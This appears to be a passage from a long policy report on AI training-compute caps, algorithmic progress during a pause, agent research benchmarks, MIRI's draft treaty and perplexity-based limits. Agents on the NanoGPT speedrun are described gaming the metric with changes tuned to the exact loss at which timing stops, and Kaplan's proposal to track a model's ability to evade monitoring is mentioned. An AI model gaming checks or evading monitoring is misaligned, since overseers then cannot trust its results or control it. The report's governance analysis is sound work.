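Davidson also argues that researchers can get more out of the same chips by thinking more and better. They can choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. Whitfill and Wu accept this as the main reason to think that labour might replace compute. They reject the related idea that better algorithms relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Better algorithms also make the final run more effective by the same proportion, so the number of experiments per final run stays the same.

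Davidson observes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though frontier runs have grown so fast that near-frontier experiments haven't become more plentiful. This suggests that researchers may be able to make up for missing experiment compute, but it is weaker evidence than the argument about better use of chips, because other inputs were growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Steady progress under those conditions is little evidence that progress would continue if compute were fixed.

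### How well AI agents choose experiments

Researchers can now test directly whether AI agents get more out of a fixed amount of experiment compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each attempt had one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The tested model chose which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. This separates skill at choosing experiments, which the paper calls experimental taste, from coding skill.

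Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the same problems with the same coding agent and no other AI help. Models were measured against the best expert attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. If the same gain applied to a whole research programme, it would more than offset a total-compute cap that halved the compute available for experiments. But the multiplier measures how much sooner a model reaches the same result on the same chip. It doesn't show that a company could do the same work in the same time with half the chips, because researchers can learn more from ten experiments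 run one after another than from ten run at once.

The compute multiplier of the best models at any given time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final score relative to the expert's, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and this rate has not increased. Agents are rapidly getting better at matching an expert's result with little compute, but are improving more slowly at surpassing it. The final score may be the more relevant measure in a pause of several years, because researchers would have plenty of time and would need results that they could not have reached otherwise.

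When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, and it would be even less reliable during a pause because each point on the trend is a newly trained model. A cap on new training would interrupt the trend unless post-training alone could sustain it.

At realistic efficiency, 40 hours on an H100 provide about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. TasteVal is therefore good evidence about the kind of research that almost any cap would still allow. It does not test whether agents can tell from small experiments which methods will work in very large models.

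### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

An earlier experiment found agents less useful. In July 2026, METR measured what agents could add to the NanoGPT speedrun after human contestants had worked on it for two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found some improvements cheaply, but their returns fell much faster than human contestants' did, and their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending.

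METR estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents stop being better value than people. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents started from a training-speed record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. Two older models produced no speedup that METR could reproduce.

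The horizons depend heavily on the guess about human labour. If the labour for a 1% speedup costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, they drop to $120 and $160. The size of the agents' improvements is more informative because it doesn't depend on this guess, and it was small. Much of the agents' work was adjusting settings, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the speedup. Some of the rest came from changes that worked only because they were tuned to the exact loss at which the contest stops timing.

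A lack of compute does not explain the result. Each agent had 32 H100 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts. The human contestants mostly tried their ideas on a single chip, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. For models this small, a cap would still allow far more compute than anyone in the contest used, but agents of that generation could not use it to produce many good ideas.

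TasteVal's results look better partly because it tested newer models and partly because its problems were new. The easy improvements were still available to the agents, whereas in the speedrun contestants had already made them. A frontier company's training code is probably more like the speedrun, since skilled people have worked on it for years, but it is also far larger and has more parts that nobody has had time to improve.

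### What agents already do at OpenAI

The best evidence on real research comes from OpenAI's records of its own staff. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay. Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

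*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from the autumn. Without help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

These tasks come from a frontier company's daily work, so they are better evidence than a benchmark of what agents could do during a pause. Most of the skills involved, such as finding bugs or analysing results, should be as useful for a run below the cap as for a larger one. But completing such tasks does not necessarily improve algorithms. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still decide which ideas to pursue.

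The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't show how many extra experiments the agents made possible. It also expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits. If an agent can prepare in an hour an experiment that used to take a researcher a week to prepare, the researcher will want to run many more experiments. Agents would then do more to raise the value of scarce compute than to replace it.

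Agents also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This use could keep growing under a per-run cap, but under a total-compute cap, each chip that runs an agent is one fewer for experiments. A company would then have to decide how best to split its chips between the two, and the elasticity of substitution would matter a great deal.

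### Whether research by AI could speed itself up

Better algorithms produce better models, which can help find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this process a self-sustaining acceleration if progress in AI capabilities would keep speeding up even after training compute, human labour and other outside inputs stopped growing. A pause would come close to those conditions, so their calculation helps assess how much AI agents could make up for missing experiment compute.

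The process sustains itself if

$r \times u \times s > 1$

in simplified notation. The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ to 1. For $s$ they use 6.5, the number of points by which Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The remaining term, $u$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

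To see how close AI is to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

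The 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues say the effect per point appears to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current rate.

The threshold is just as uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Putting these into the same formula lowers the threshold to between 8% and 13%. The observed 9% is above the low end of that range, so the calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. It is mainly useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

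A cap on training would also interrupt a step that the formula leaves out. Someone has to use a better algorithm to train a better model before the algorithm helps with research. Suppose the best existing model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a cap limits new runs to 10²⁵ FLOP. Algorithms would have to become five times as efficient before a new model could match the old one, which would take about a year and a half if efficiency tripled every year. Until then, new models would add nothing to the research that the existing model could already do. The delay would be shorter if the rule allowed companies to keep improving the existing model by reinforcement learning.

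The shortage of experiments could weaken the process further. If compute and labour are complements, each additional index point adds less to research as agents become abundant while experiments stay scarce. Some forecasts omit this effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour in research but explicitly excludes limits on training and experiment compute. Such a model can show whether a shortage of researchers would stop an acceleration, but not whether a cap on compute would.

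### Which improvements agents would speed up

Agents probably help most with improvements that take little compute to test. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in running models efficiently and in getting more capability out of finished models than in designing new architectures, because testing an architecture takes compute-intensive training runs. A per-run cap would widen the difference. Companies could test better tools, prompts and serving software at full scale on their existing frontier models and benefit immediately, but they could test new pretraining methods only below the cap.

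Making one step of building a model much more efficient can have little effect on the total compute needed. Suppose half the compute goes into a step that agents can improve and half into one that they can't. If agents make the first step ten times more efficient, the total falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold efficiency gain. Even if the first step needed no compute, the gain would be only 2-fold. The example with an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same numbers because both parts are indispensable. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI also improves the remaining part.

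More ideas from small experiments would also leave researchers with more to test after a pause. If the pause capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, testing ten promising methods separately at 10²⁵ afterwards would take a tenth of the compute of a final run of 10²⁷. If agents tripled the number of methods, the tests would take three tenths. Researchers could save compute by testing several methods together, but if the combination did badly, they would need further runs to find out which method was responsible. Agents could plan these tests well and analyse them quickly, but the tests would still need large runs.

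## Whether a cap on training runs needs limits on research too

If researchers and AI agents keep finding better methods in small runs, a fixed FLOP cap will restrict capability less every year. The designers of a pause can respond by limiting research as well, repeatedly lowering the cap, or capping something other than compute.

The main provision of an early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. Two years later, researchers at MIRI published a draft that includes both a cap and limits on research.

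### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. To make these limits enforceable, the agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

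These limits are strict enough that they would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, which would make the first models trained at the limit more capable than today's models trained with the same compute.

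If algorithmic research continued, a fixed cap on training compute would keep loosening. According to Forethought, Scher and colleagues assume in their draft agreement that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP now. They therefore want to prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that such a ban may be "controversial and normally a bad idea".

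Scher and colleagues want the research ban to be narrow, but it would be hard to decide which research to include. The Muon optimizer, for example, began in the speedrun, and companies now use it to train some very large models. A regulator reading the original experiments would have had little reason to see them as a step toward superintelligence.

### Progress that governments cannot undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) starts from the same kind of agreement and asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is continued algorithmic progress, which is hard to undo because a government can't make people forget a method they know, even if it can lower a cap or close a data center.

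Barnett describes two problems that better methods would cause. Developers could eventually train dangerous models below the cap, so governments would have to lower it. People could also train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, governments probably couldn't control AI through compute at all.

The limits in the MIRI draft let us estimate how soon the second problem would arise. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. The table shows how long it would take for a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP to need only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or only the 10²² FLOP that anyone may use without approval.

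| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 16 H100s could train it in a year | Time until it needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 3.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 3× | 1.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 0.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 0.4 years | 1.1 years |

These times are probably too short if gains depend on scale, because a smaller run would benefit less from the new methods. The lowest rate is close to the rate given in earlier sections for pretraining at a fixed size, and the highest is Scher's average for how quickly developers catch up with existing models.

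Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, citing estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the highest estimate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of almost 8 in six months, which would justify limiting research that soon, but at the lowest it would fall by a factor of only 1.7. The highest estimate also includes gains from copying stronger models, and those gains would run out during a pause.

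Limits on research could fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to keep track of them. Governments that won't open military data centers to inspectors may also keep classified research programs closed, and a country with no secret program would have trouble proving that it has none.

Barnett thinks it helps enforcement that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, since others might notice if those people disappeared into a secret project. But many more people may be able to find useful methods, because about half of the 36 innovations Barnett studied needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did.

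AI agents would make limits on research even harder to enforce. Interviewing researchers achieves little if AI systems can do the research, and the agreement would let people keep using existing models. To stop AI systems from doing research, inspectors would have to check what people use those models for, which is much more intrusive than counting chips or looking for large training runs.

### The case for a cap alone

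Forethought draws the opposite policy conclusion from the evidence that most past gains in pretraining depended on growing training runs. If progress would have been much slower without that growth, the assumed threefold annual fall is too fast once runs stop growing. A hard cap would then work better than MIRI expects, and there would be less need to ban research.

Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 13 months for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over five years, that would be about a 25-fold gain, compared with 243-fold if efficiency tripled every year.

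The MIRI draft would allow runs a million times larger, so the rough rate of 1.6 times a year for runs held at 10²³ FLOP is more relevant. Both rates include one-time gains from methods that developers already use, but neither includes better data or reinforcement learning.

The intended length of the pause matters at least as much. If algorithms improve 1.6 times a year, a cap loosens by a factor of only 2.6 in two years, and governments could offset that by lowering the cap. Over 20 years, the factor would be 12,000. Nobody can forecast algorithmic progress that far ahead, but even 1.2 times a year would multiply to 38. Forethought's argument is therefore fairly strong for a pause of a few years, but relying on it for a pause of decades would mostly postpone the problem.

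Limits on research could also reduce the jump in capabilities when a pause ends, a purpose that Forethought's argument doesn't cover. Some of the methods that researchers accumulate during the pause would save much more compute in large runs than in runs under the cap. A government that plans to lift the cap abruptly might therefore want to restrict research even if the cap is working well.

### Holding back algorithms while compute grows

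The same reasoning makes the reverse policy, slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow, look harder. The AI 2040 plan, as Forethought describes it, would attempt this while the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Forethought expects the larger runs to undermine the attempt, because they make scale-dependent methods more obvious and bring new ones within reach.

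Suppose researchers have ignored a method because it improves efficiency by only 10% at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 10³² FLOP, its advantage would be about fourfold if it grew as slowly as that of the Ant Group's mixture-of-experts design, or about 50-fold if it grew as quickly as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM. Even a badly tuned version would stand out in a simple comparison at that scale, so the plan would depend on researchers not trying the method or not being allowed to use it.

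Very few developers could afford a run of 10³² FLOP, so a government could require each of them to use an approved recipe. That would be easier to check than a ban on research in small runs, although the developers would know how much they were giving up and would have a strong incentive to cheat.

Forethought considers the dependence of past algorithmic gains on scale moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail unless compute is limited too. It is more cautious about forecasting, because the methods that become useful at 10³² FLOP may be far more or less valuable than those that work at 10²⁷ FLOP.

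### If later gains depend less on scale

Both of Forethought's policy conclusions rest on the assumption that future gains will depend on scale as past ones did. If new methods instead saved the same proportion of compute at every size, a fixed cap would become less restrictive at nearly the full rate of algorithmic progress, and the case for limiting research would be stronger. The AI 2040 plan would become easier to carry out, because larger runs would no longer reveal gains that did not appear in small ones.

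A pause could itself shift progress toward methods that work well in small runs, because researchers would turn to them. Better data could shift progress the same way, since much of its benefit already appears in small runs. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it needs a strong base model, which developers would already have.

Governments could try to learn which case they were in by starting with a cap alone and testing the best legal models every year. If those models improved quickly, governments could lower the cap and begin to restrict research. Waiting is dangerous because the methods behind the improvement would already be widely known by then. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Waiting is less risky if the cap starts well below the compute that a dangerous model would need, as the MIRI draft intends.

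### Limiting how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed a limit that would not loosen as pretraining methods improve. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability $p_i$ at each of $n$ positions, then

$L = -\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$

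where $L$, the log-perplexity, is the pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

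Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the broader case in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they want limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, and that Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure.

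A perplexity limit tightens automatically in terms of compute. With the scaling law $L = aC^{-b}$ and a limit of $L^*$, the largest legal training run is

$C_{\max} = (a/L^*)^{1/b}$

Better methods reduce $a$, so $C_{\max}$ falls. If a developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the limit today and methods improve threefold a year, it will need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Whether a gain depends on scale doesn't matter, because the limit applies to the result of the run. Under a compute cap, the same progress would make legal models better.

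Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fitted under a compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet the company's pretraining loss has kept falling, with a large drop in an unreleased model from November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A perplexity limit could have stopped some of those models no matter how little compute they used.

But this kind of limit would not stop companies from stockpiling better training methods, a point *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes to Anthropic. As methods improved, more groups would also have enough compute to break the limit. In the same example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to break it after a little over four years. Regulators would therefore have to watch ever-smaller clusters, as they would under a compute cap.

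### Ways around a perplexity limit

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's openness but raised three objections to using pretraining loss as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't capture progress from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his examples: GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, although o1 is much more capable, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 is more capable.

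The gap can persist for years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 is only slightly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. However, the chart may understate the progress in pretraining because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o.

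In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a reduction in perplexity. He fitted the Epoch AI Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' perplexity and their release dates. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when perplexity was measured on web text instead of code.

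Ivanov concludes that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress if the result also holds for closed models, which is far from certain. Even then, progress could slow by more than half. The 19 models improved while developers could still learn from ever-stronger models, including by distillation, and a limit on everyone would remove some of that help. But companies would move people and compute into post-training, which could make the slowdown smaller.

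Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains the letter, but it could be as capable as any other model. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler changes to the training data or procedure might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

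Even honest developers would have trouble comparing their results. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (log-perplexity), according to Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this, and Ivanov made a similar correction.

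Kaplan's last objection is that companies would shift effort toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A perplexity limit without a limit on post-training could therefore shift research toward methods that are harder to make safe.

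Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would cover gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and better data, regardless of the size of the training run. It would depend on tests that developers can't easily game, and a model might still improve after the test through better tools or more computation per answer. Tracking how much AI speeds up research would let regulators see how quickly companies were finding new methods, even while every released model stayed within the limit.

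## How much progress a three-year pause would store up

How hard governments should try to limit research depends partly on how much progress would build up if they didn't. As an illustration, assume that the largest training runs take 10²⁶ FLOP when a per-run cap stops them from growing, that the cap lasts three years, and that runs would otherwise have grown fourfold a year. Without the cap, the largest runs would have grown 64-fold, to 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

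### What builds up under the cap

If methods improve by a factor of $r$ a year at a fixed run size, they improve by $r^3$ during the three-year pause. A capability that first needed 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the cap, can be reached within the cap after $\ln 10/\ln r$ years. The three rates in the table cover most of the range of earlier estimates, from the NanoGPT speedrun to Anson Ho's overall guess.

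| Yearly gain at fixed size | Gain after three years | Time until the 10²⁷ FLOP capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.1× | 4.9 years |
| 3× | 27× | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 1,000× | 1 year |

At the lowest rate of progress, no one can legally train a model with that capability during the pause. At the highest rate, companies can do so after a year, and by the end of the pause a training run at the cap can produce a model that would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train with today's methods.

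The two higher rates may be too high for a period of fixed compute, because researchers measured them while training runs were growing. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$, so if training compute grows fourfold a year, methods appear to improve 1.5-fold a year relative to the LSTM even if nobody invents anything. Dividing a measured rate of 3 by 1.5 leaves about 2, and at that rate methods would improve eightfold during the pause instead of 27-fold. This correction is rough because some estimates use a newer baseline.

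Very small runs suggest an even lower rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach's team combined its measurements at about 10¹⁵ FLOP with published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. The team estimated a total gain of about 76-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 1.5 times a year. But those runs were a hundred billion times smaller than the cap in this example, and methods that help little at that size may help much more at 10²⁶ FLOP.

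The tenfold rate also partly reflects catching up with stronger models, a source of progress that would run out during a pause. Ho and colleagues got the same rate from the cheapest models at each capability level, but they call that method "quite unreliable". Even the threefold rate could be far too high. If Whitfill's first-pass correction for selection bias held in full, methods would improve only 1.4-fold in three years.

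But most of these estimates largely miss post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improves threefold a year, though the company gave no reasoning for it. Multiplying that by a 1.6-fold yearly gain from pretraining would give 4.8-fold a year, or about 110-fold over the three-year pause. The pretraining evidence best fits a yearly rate between 1.6-fold and threefold, but a higher overall rate is quite possible.

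### What survives in a larger run

Some of these gains would shrink or disappear in runs much larger than the ones researchers used to find them. Suppose half of the gain, measured in logarithms, survives in a run 64 times larger. The surviving gain is then the square root of the original, which is 2.0-fold, 5.2-fold or 32-fold. One half is a guess, because no company has published how often its methods fail at larger scale.

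The example also assumes that a company will have enough compute for a run of 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap ends. Recent growth makes that plausible. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that would increase it about 35-fold over three years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

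During a pause, companies would still want chips for customers and experiments, but would have less reason to build data centers for enormous single training runs. If spending stayed flat and computing power per dollar rose 1.3-fold a year, available compute would grow only 2.2-fold in three years.

With the full 64-fold increase, the example gives the following effective compute, in multiples of a 10²⁶ FLOP run using the methods known at the start of the pause.

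| Yearly gain at fixed size | Best new model under the cap after three years | First run with 64 times the compute | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.1 | 130 | 32-fold |
| 3× | 27 | 330 | 12-fold |
| 10× | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2-fold |

Faster algorithmic progress makes the final model better but makes the jump in capability smaller when the cap is lifted. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, most of the progress has already reached the public in models trained under the cap, and the larger run adds little because many of the methods work less well at that scale. If they improve 1.6-fold a year, the cap holds AI back much more and the larger run adds much more. If all the methods worked equally well in the larger run, the jump would be 64-fold in every row, because it would come entirely from the extra compute.

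A method whose gain grows with scale would make the jump larger. If the gain grows as $C^{0.25}$, a run 64 times larger multiplies it by about 2.8. In the middle row, one such method would raise the large run's effective compute from 330 to about 940, and the jump from 12-fold to 35-fold.

That exponent is close to the one for the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, the steepest well-known case. The advantage of the Ant Group's mixture-of-experts design would grow only about 1.5-fold over the same range. Forethought imagines a method that would cut compute needs threefold if discovered today but a hundredfold if discovered later, when training runs are larger. With an exponent of 0.25, the savings would grow that much only if runs used more than a million times as much compute, so a three-year pause would not produce such a large increase from a single method of this kind.

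### Testing the stored methods

When the cap ends, companies could put all their stored methods into the largest run at once, but if the methods worked badly together, the run would waste months on their biggest cluster. A more cautious company would first train models with 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and compare the results with its forecasts.

If the final run takes 100 days, these two tests take about 6 and 25 days on the same cluster, assuming equal efficiency. If everything goes well, the company has its new model after 131 days. If the larger test does worse than the forecast, repeating it four times to find the cause would take as long as the final run. Researchers could use smaller repeats for problems that already show up at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and drop the methods that fail at that scale.

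After a pause, researchers would also have to revisit ideas they had rejected. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2, even though researchers could have thought of both then. Some methods might even make models under the cap worse but larger ones better. A company leaving a pause would have, at best, old notes on such methods. It would have to test them again in large runs, and most would not be ready in time for its first large model.

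The gain would therefore come in stages over perhaps a year or two. Methods with large, well-tested savings would go into the first big run, while smaller improvements would need more tests. Some improvements that depend on scale might not appear until the second or third generation of models. This would leave more time to respond than a single jump would, though the first stage could still be large.

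### Resuming at the old rate or catching up

Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts describes two simplified models of how fast companies could use the stored gains. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause delays everything by its own length. In the other, laboratories return at once to the path they would otherwise have followed. The essay also considers a model of GPT-4's size trained in 2018. The closer that model would have come to GPT-4's performance, the more lost progress a developer can recover by scaling up suddenly.

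Both models need a small change here because methods keep improving under the cap. Suppose they improve threefold a year with or without the pause. Without the cap, training runs would also grow fourfold a year, so effective compute would grow twelvefold. Three years of improvement under the cap raise effective compute 27-fold, which is about 16 months of normal progress, so the pause delays progress by about 20 months.

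If growth then resumes at the old rate, developers stay 20 months behind where they would have been and reach an effective compute of 330 about a year after the cap ends. If they can instead do the 64-fold larger run immediately, they are still eight months behind, because half of the gain from methods is lost in the larger run. Adding the 131 days for tests and training would put them about a year behind by the time the model was ready.

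If algorithmic progress at fixed size is 1.6 times a year, developers who resume are 27 months behind, compared with five months if they catch up with an immediate large run. At ten times a year, they are 14 months behind if they resume and 11 if they catch up. The choice therefore matters most when algorithmic progress at fixed size is slow, because nearly all the lost time can then be made up only with more compute.

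A more detailed model gives an answer between the two. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed in the main scenario. Compute doubles every six months even during a pause, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. If the pause comes at the start and lasts $\delta$ months, a milestone that would have come in month $t$ comes in month $t_p$ instead, where

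$2^{t_p/12} = 2^{t/12} + 2^{\delta/12} - 1$

A 12-month pause delays the end of the period by only about five months. A 36-month pause moves the end from month 18 to month 39.6, so the period takes less than four months once the pause is over. Research then goes eight times as fast because the company has 64 times the compute. The period still ends almost 22 months late, so the company recovers about 14 of the 36 months.

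This catch-up is very fast, given that Gan's pause stops capability research and stores no new methods. Stored methods would make it faster. But in the model, research compute turns smoothly into capability, whereas in the example above, a single sequence of large tests and a final run took more than four months. Compute in the model also keeps growing whatever happens to the company, which Gan lists as a limitation.

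Catching up quickly isn't necessarily more dangerous in this model. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company later spends less time with each dangerous model. The result depends on assuming that the danger of moving to a stronger model grows no faster than the speed of the move. Without that assumption, a rapid catch-up could raise the chance of catastrophe, which is the usual worry about overhang.

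More compute would also make it easier for someone to break the pause. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind would at first need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After both had paused for two years, it would need less than six months, because it would have more chips. A voluntary agreement in that example holds until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. Both dates fall before the three-year mark, but they also depend on assumed payoffs. An agreement that collapsed early would have stored up less progress, but companies might then rush into large training runs with less testing.

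### A forecast in which compute drives algorithms

In the example, algorithmic progress continues at a steady rate regardless of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

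In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

$\dfrac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $E$ is experiment compute. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a while, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

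$g_Y = \theta\left(g_C + \dfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E\right)$

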